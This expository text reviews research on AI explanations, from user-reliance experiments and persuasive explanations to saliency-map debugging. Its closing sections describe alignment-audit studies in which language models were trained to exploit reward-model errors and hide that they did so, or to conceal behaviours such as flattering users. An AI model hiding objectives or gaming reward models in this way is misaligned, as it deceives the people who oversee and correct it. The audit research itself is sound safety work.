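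The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra ones added $700,000 and made the predicted price far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. In a second experiment, the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels and got the same result from 750 new participants.

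These participants had an accurate and complete account of a simple model, and it made them worse at noticing a large error. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment, and two further experiments support this. The disadvantage disappeared when people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and also when a message warned them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A bank could avoid the harm with fairly little effort, but even with the warning, people who saw the coefficients were no better at correcting the error than people who did not.

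The researchers benefited from being able to read the model. They designed the odd apartment after seeing from the coefficients how much a bathroom raised the predicted price. They knew how linear models work and were looking for a weakness, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments. An expert who reads a model in this way can warn its users or vouch for it. Jacovi and Miller count the users' resulting trust as extrinsic, since it rests on the expert's opinion rather than the users' own understanding. This is a reason to make a model readable to experts, but not necessarily to display its workings to everyone who uses it.

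### Explanations of right and wrong advice

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time, so it would have been better to use the AI without them. Because the AI was more accurate, an explanation would have improved people's results even if it only persuaded them to agree with the AI more often.

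Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so someone who agreed with it every time would gain little. The tasks were to decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which marked the influential words in a review or gave a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

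On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89 percent of the time. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88 percent, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, though, explanations raised accuracy by about five points even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes about books on their own, and so learned to be careful with its advice.

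The kind of explanation may matter as well. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues that compared saliency explanations with examples of similar cases, on a task with tables of data and a task with text. Only the examples improved overall performance. Examples came last in the ranking by Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues because they leave the most for the reader to work out. Perhaps having to work more out makes people think about the case instead of just accepting the answer.

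### Averages over many experiments

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on its task, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They express each result as g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

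The relative skill of the people and the AI made a large difference. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually beat both. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own. One of the studies shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
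| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, the people who most need a system's help are the least able to judge its explanations, which weakens the case for using explanations to protect laypeople.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update on generative AI, which includes language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone.

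That may mean explanations by language models are more useful than earlier kinds. But the experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks or participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. Explanations could also produce the same pattern by persuading people to agree with the system more often, which improves their results if the system is usually right. The analysis links explanations to improvements over people working alone, but it does not show whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers.

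### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give reasons with their answers to questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out that these reasons are arguments that the answer is correct and don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. In an experiment, they gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with prepared answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

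Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers did so.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems they could not check themselves, taken from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, so a tendency to agree could not improve their score. Different groups saw the answer alone, the model's written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The third column below is calculated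 from the published figures.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. But people did learn something from an argument for the answer, which raised their acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5. Every group given an explanation also made more correct judgments than the group without one. However, each group had only 25 people and about 200 judgments, so differences of a few points may well be chance. The two-sided arguments stand out because they raised the acceptance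 of right answers and lowered the acceptance of wrong ones.

The best evidence for the argument comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026). They gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, selected so that 40 percent were wrong. Each of four groups saw different additional information.

| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
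|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Persuasion alone could not have produced both effects. This group was also the only one to score above the AI's 60 percent. With 20 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the advantage was large and statistically significant. These participants still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

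The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent after they saw the answer and was 49 percent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

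A likely reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. A reader can compare each step with the text and may notice where a bad argument goes wrong, whereas checking a verbal description of a visual pattern may be almost as hard as solving the puzzle. This explanation would also fit the results of Kim and colleagues, whose participants became more careful when they found a contradiction or could look up a source.

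The researchers fixed the share of wrong answers in these experiments, so the results show how people respond to mistakes, not how often today's models make them. As models improve, a person who always agrees with them will be right more often. If a model is right 99 percent of the time, that person will be too, but will catch none of the model's errors, and catching errors is often the reason for having a person check the model.

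### How explanations become persuasive

Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning that researchers who rely on people's opinions of explanations may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a bank tries two styles of explanation and keeps the one that loan officers rate more highly. If officers like short, confident reasons, the bank will keep the style that leaves out complications and doubts. After several rounds of such choices, the explanations may be very good at winning approval without being any better at revealing when the model is wrong.

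Developers of language models make choices like this on a large scale. Kim and colleagues note that developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and that people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations. The training therefore rewards detail that sounds convincing, and accuracy only as far as the people comparing the answers can recognise it.

People's ratings of an explanation often don't match how much it helps them. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 57 percent of people found the AI useful when it showed only a recommendation and its confidence. With one kind of expert-written explanation, 70 percent did, but their decisions were not significantly better. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants rated the full written reasoning and its summaries least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, yet the group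 shown the full reasoning tied for the most correct judgments. Palod and colleagues also cite a study in which people who saw only one kind of explanation rated unfaithful ones as just as trustworthy as genuine ones.

Herman also asks when it becomes unethical to manipulate an explanation to persuade users better. Gilpin and colleagues consider it especially bad to optimise an explanation to hide a system's undesirable features. A bank would do this if it knew that its model penalised part-time work and chose a style of explanation that never mentioned the penalty. Simplifications that help most users but mislead a few are harder to judge. For example, "low income" may be a close enough explanation for nearly every refused applicant but wrong for one refused mainly because of a missed payment.

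### Uncertainty, better measurements and answers people can check

One way to reduce the danger is to show people how uncertain the system is. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, a confidence score with no explanation did as well as any of the explanations. The score has to be accurate, though, and the researchers first had to correct their language model's raw scores, which matched its real error rate poorly.

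Even an accurate score does not show which of two equally uncertain answers is wrong. In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, probabilities did not improve accuracy. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports similar limits for marking the uncertain words in an answer and for withholding direct answers. Both measures reduced reliance on wrong answers, but they often took extra time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. People who become more suspicious in general also reject more right answers.

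Bansal and colleagues tested a system that explained its recommended answer and, when its confidence was low, also explained the runner-up. As intended, people agreed with the system less often when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The second explanation could make them doubt the recommendation without showing them which answer was right.

Developers can also judge explanations by the decisions people make with them rather than by ratings. They should report results for right and wrong advice separately, since an explanation can raise overall accuracy just by persuading people to follow the advice. Participants should also have something at risk. Jacovi and Miller argue that trust does not exist without risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing of interest. Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for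 each correct judgment, which gave them a reason to concentrate, but they had far less at stake than a doctor responsible for a patient.

The most promising approach is to help people check the answer. Sources, arguments on both sides, warnings about unusual cases and asking people for their own estimate first all did this to some extent. None of these requires the model to be transparent. People can check an answer against a linked source without knowing how the model produced it. The explanations that worked so well on the LSAT questions gave readers arguments they could test, and those arguments did not have to match the model's real reasoning.

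This approach works only where people can check. A loan officer can look up whether an applicant missed a payment, but cannot check whether the applicant will default until the bank has made the loan. For predictions like this, the officer can judge only the model's reasons and its record. An explanation is useful only if it gives the reasons the model actually used and the officer knows enough about lending to recognise a bad reason.

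## Whether transparency helps engineers find and fix faults

Explanations that do little for the loan officer who uses a model may still help the engineer who debugs it. The officer judges one recommendation at a time, often within minutes. The engineer wants to know whether the model has learned something that will make it fail later, can spend days finding out, and can then change the model.

Much of the research concerns spurious cues, which predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. The argument for using explanations to find them has four steps:

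1. The test data may contain the same cue as the training data, so a model that relies on it still scores well.
2. An explanation shows which cue the model relies on.
3. An engineer sees that it is the wrong cue.
4. Knowing the cue, the engineer can repair the model.

The 2015 additive pneumonia model fits all four steps, because doctors could see and remove its misleading asthma pattern, which tests on the same hospitals' records would not have revealed. But that model was readable by design. With a black box, the engineer depends on a post hoc explanation, which may be unfaithful or hard to read.

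### A classifier that learned from message headers

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from online discussion groups to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It correctly classified 94 percent of the messages held out of training. But LIME's explanations of individual predictions gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

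To test the classifier on other data, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second version after deleting many of the unhelpful words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on discussion-group messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

An engineer who relied on the usual test would have chosen the original, which was only a little better than guessing on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues then showed online workers explanations from both classifiers and asked which would do better in the real world. The workers were not experts in machine learning, but they were good at picking the cleaned version, which only required knowing that "Posting" is not a religious term.

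Workers also repaired the original classifier. Ten of them each looked at explanations of ten messages and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker. Five new workers then reviewed each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more reviewed each of the fifty that resulted. Over the three rounds, each chain of three workers worked for about 11 minutes in total and deleted about 200 words on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the workers had seen those pages. The repair worked better when a program chose messages that covered many influential words than when it chose them at random.

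This experiment supports every step of the argument, but the case was a favourable one. The explanations consisted of words, so anyone could read them, and deleting a word is an easy repair. The web pages also showed the problem without any explanation. An engineer with data from a second source can see that accuracy has fallen, but not which words are responsible. Explanations are most useful when the engineer has no such data or needs to find the cause.

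### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

With images, the engineer usually has to work from a saliency map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods of making one. The method uses an image network's last layer that still contains information about where things are in the picture. This layer consists of many channels, each a grid of numbers (14 by 14 in some well-known networks) that are high wherever the network has detected a certain pattern.

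To explain the score y for one class, such as "nurse", Grad-CAM first calculates how sensitive y is to each cell of a channel Aₖ. It averages these gradients over all Z cells to get a single weight for the channel:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ

It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the channels cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

L = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose a network has two channels with four cells each, one responding to long hair and the other to stethoscopes. For the hair channel, the gradients of the "nurse" score are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.3. For the stethoscope channel, they are −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.2, which average −0.2.

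| Part of the picture | Hair channel | Stethoscope channel | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.4 | 0 |

The finished map marks the top left of the picture. The method keeps only positive evidence, so the bottom half is blank even though the stethoscope there counted against "nurse". In a real network the channels also have no labels, so an engineer who sees a bright patch over someone's head has to work out whether the network responded to the hair, the face or a cap.

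### Doctors, nurses and a biased image search

Selvaraju and colleagues used these maps to debug a network that classifies people in images as doctors or nurses. They trained it on the top 250 image search results for each word. It did well on other images from the same search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82 percent. The maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and it had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The search results were heavily skewed, with men making up 78 percent of the doctors and women 93 percent of the nurses.

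The researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, which then reached 90 percent accuracy. This is one of the few experiments with an image network in which a saliency map led to a repair and the researchers measured the result.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Selvaraju and colleagues report the 90 percent for "a more balanced test set", and the 82 percent may come from different images. The maps may also have been unnecessary. The drop in accuracy had already revealed a problem, and anyone who sorted the network's mistakes by gender, or counted the men and women in the 500 training images, could have found the cause. The experiment shows that a map can lead an engineer to a fault, but it did not test whether using maps works better than examining the errors and the data.

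### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues compared people's judgments with and without explanations. They trained a classifier on 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier labelled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

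The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions. Each explanation marked the patches of the picture that had contributed to the classifier's prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

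The explanations clearly helped these students recognise the cue, but nearly half of them had already thought of snow, since both mistakes suggested it. No comparison group looked at the pictures again without explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking about them for longer. The researchers had also built the classifier to be bad, so the experiment did not involve repairing it.

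### A source tag on pictures of horses

A better example is a fault that nobody planted. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs for recognising 20 kinds of object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two such programs. One was a deep neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patterns from different areas of an image. They scored almost equally on horses, with 81.6 out of 100 for the network and 80.5 for the classifier.

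Saliency maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation marked the horse and its rider for the network, but for the classifier they marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. The test pictures had the tags too, so the problem did not show in the classifier's score. The study's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

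Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the maps by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier called it a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the network's answer. These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show directly that the tag changes the classifier's answer. But nobody had thought to test the tag before seeing the maps.

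Samek and colleagues report that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, and that researchers made such discoveries "rather accidentally" while closely examining suspicious explanations. This suggests that explanations can reveal a fault that ordinary testing misses, but it does not show how often they do. Nobody knows how many similar faults people have missed while looking at saliency maps.

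### Sorting explanations by the thousand

Nobody can look carefully at a saliency map for every picture in a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person only has to inspect a few groups. SpRAy makes a map for every picture of one class, shrinks the maps to the same size, and links each map to the ones most like it. It then groups maps that have many links to each other and few to the rest.

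The program finds the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix, D − W. W has a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and D is a diagonal matrix that lists how many links each map has. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if there are four maps, with map 1 linked only to map 2 and map 3 linked only to map 4, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

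SpRAy found four groups of maps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The maps marked a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the source tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and the other for wide ones.

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag, but SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network that they had missed when inspecting maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network required square pictures, so a program had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced a strip of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its predictions. This is good evidence that explanations can expose an unsuspected cue, at least when a program sorts the maps first.

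Samek and colleagues report another case from a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. SpRAy showed that some of the network's "garbage truck" answers depended on a watermark in the bottom left corner of the picture. Only the training pictures had this watermark, so relying on it made the network less accurate on the test pictures.

### A repair that introduced another cue

Samek and colleagues also found and repaired a fault. They trained a network to sort photographs of faces into eight age groups, and it chose the right group 56.5 percent of the time. Saliency maps showed that it treated a broad smile as evidence against the oldest group, people over 60, presumably because few older people in the training pictures were smiling.

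They gave the network an extra stage of training on a large collection of celebrity photographs, assuming that celebrities would smile more often in old age. Accuracy rose to 63.0 percent, and the maps no longer showed smiles counting against the oldest group. But the network now seemed to rely on glasses to recognise older men. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend checking and improving a model repeatedly.

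The maps helped the researchers choose the extra data and notice that the repair was incomplete. The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence for the method, because training on about 260,000 more faces would probably have helped even if nobody had known about the smiles. To separate the effect of the maps from that of the extra data, researchers would have to compare this repair with one that used the same amount of extra data chosen without the maps.

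### Why a known fault proves less than a blind test

The researchers in the wolf experiment knew that the classifier relied on snow, so they could choose pictures that made the fault visible and recognise a good explanation. An engineer with a new model does not know which cue to look for, or whether the model has a fault at all. A fair test therefore has to include sound models as well as faulty ones, without telling participants which models are faulty or what the faults are.

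Tests of whether explanations help engineers find faults need to include sound models, because an explanation that made engineers suspicious of every model would also expose every fault. Suppose a company trains 100 models and five of them rely on a spurious cue. Using saliency maps, its engineers reject four of the five faulty models but also 19 of the 95 sound ones (20 percent), so only 4 of the 23 rejected models are faulty. A test that used only faulty models would show a success rate of 80 percent and miss the false alarms.

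In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers. In one set of training pictures, every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier correctly sorted 97 percent of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, with no animals. Saliency maps from the methods they tried gave weight to the background, so an engineer could have seen the fault from the maps.

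The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10 percent of the training pictures, then compared the map for each mislabelled picture with the map from a classifier trained on the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. An engineer looking at the maps would therefore have had little chance of telling which pictures were mislabelled.

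In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most people who saw the background model noticed that the maps did not mark what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

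### Cues that nobody mentioned

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a test in which some people did not know what to look for, described in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training picture of one class. For example, one model estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and every training X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other pictures changed its answer to the class trained with that cue more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

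When a faulty model was given a picture with the tag, the saliency maps usually marked the tag, but maps from sound models marked it too. The table shows how closely maps made from plain gradients matched an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Task | Faulty model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from X-rays of hands | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Arthritis from X-rays of knees | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

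For dog breeds, the sound model's maps marked the tag even more closely than the faulty model's did, although the tag hardly affected the sound model's answers. An engineer who saw such a map would suspect a fault that did not exist. This risk made it important that Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of their horse pictures and checked the answer. The maps could also miss real faults, since they did not reliably reveal the blurred background even in faulty models. No map can mark the tag if none of the pictures the engineer examines contains it.

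Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend models that classify dog breeds. They told only some of them about possible spurious cues. Some people saw only predictions. Others also saw saliency maps, the training examples that had most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, the method that measures how much a named concept such as stripes matters to an answer. These are the median ratings from 1 to 5:

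| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they knew about the possible cues. Saliency maps and TCAV scores did lower people's rating of the faulty model by a point, which the predictions alone did not. An engineer who becomes a little more doubtful might investigate further, so calling the explanations "ineffective" may be slightly too harsh. TCAV is also of limited use against unknown cues, because someone has to name a concept before TCAV can test it.

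*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. Its subtitle states that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. However, the ratings above suggest that a person may not notice a cue even when the explanation contains enough information to detect it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from existing tests might not carry over to real faults, and calls for a shared collection of faulty models for researchers to test their methods on.

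### A blind audit of a language model

The faults that worry language-model developers are often harder to describe than a tag in a corner. A model may behave well in tests for reasons that would lead it to behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic compares judging a model by its apparent behaviour to King Lear's judgment of his daughters, and proposes alignment audits to look for undesired objectives behind the behaviour. Researchers use "objective" here to mean only that the model acts consistently with pursuing something across many settings.

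To test such audits, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers by imitating people's judgments. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained the language model on artificial documents that described these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

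Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them could search samples of the training data, in which about one document in 10,000 described the invented errors. Two of these three could also use sparse autoencoders to see which features were active inside the model. The times below show how long a team took to discover that the model knew about the invented errors.

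| Team | Access | Result | Hours with someone at work | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's parameters, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's parameters, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model's parameters and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

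Team 1's only member entered a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to text about errors in reward models and led directly to the artificial documents. Team 2 started from odd behaviour, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers, and took longer to find a similar feature.

Team 3 never used its access to the parameters. It wrote the opening words of the model's answers so that the model would continue as if writing in a private notebook, and noticed repeated references to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found the documents by searching for an invented name that appeared in several of them. Team 4 also noticed strange behaviour, but could not search the data and identified less than 15 percent of the errors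 that the model exploited.

The teams' times make sparse autoencoders look better than they should. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with these tools, but one auditor solved the problem before most teammates were awake. The researchers then counted that auditor as a separate team and let the others continue. The fastest team was therefore fastest partly because it was created after its only member had succeeded. Without this split, the study would have compared one team with sparse autoencoders to one without, and both succeeded.

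### Internal tools against a simple search

Marks and colleagues later checked whether a simpler tool could have replaced the sparse autoencoders. They used a small language model to find training documents similar in meaning to a query. When given the sentence that team 1 had used, this search found the same incriminating documents, so the team could have solved the problem without inspecting the model. But for some other queries, sparse autoencoders found the documents and the search did not. Keyword searches worked less often. Most combinations of terms describing an invented error failed, though "Python" with "CamelCase", a style of naming variables, succeeded.

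All three successful teams had the training data, and the unsuccessful one did not. This suggests that openness about how developers made a system can matter more for finding a fault than access to the model's parameters. That inference depends partly on the test's design, because the documents stated the invented errors outright. If an objective grew out of many small influences in the data, no such documents would exist, and tools for examining the model's internals might matter more. The audit cannot show which tool is best, because it had only four teams, which differed in size and skill.

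The teams in the blind audit knew that the model had a fault, but not what it was. All four received the same faulty model, so the experiment didn't measure how often they would have reported a fault in a sound one. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare tools fairly. An AI agent can start afresh each time. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the experiment's model that anyone can use to test auditing methods (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

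Finding the documents would probably have made a repair possible, although the teams only had to report what they found. Marks and colleagues trained a version of the model without the artificial documents. It went through the rest of the training but exploited the errors much less often. An engineer who found such documents in real training data could remove them and repeat the later stages of training. This is expensive for a large model but doesn't require understanding how the model stores what it has learned.

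### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Newer work uses many faulty models instead of one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with a set of tools the researchers choose, so they can compare tools on many faults without relying on human auditors.

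The most effective tools had other language models write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. This is closer to thorough testing than to reading the model's internals, and it fits London's view that people can learn what they need to know about a system by observing its behavior. Internal tools may still help, since OpenAI's researchers predicted a failure from their bracket-counting circuit. But they were working with a small sparse model and already knew which circuit to examine.

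Models that had learned their behaviour from artificial documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Models that had been better trained not to confess were also harder to audit. In the 2025 audit, the model had learned about the errors from artificial documents, and all three successful teams solved the problem by finding those documents. They would probably have had more trouble with a model that had learned its behaviour from demonstrations alone.
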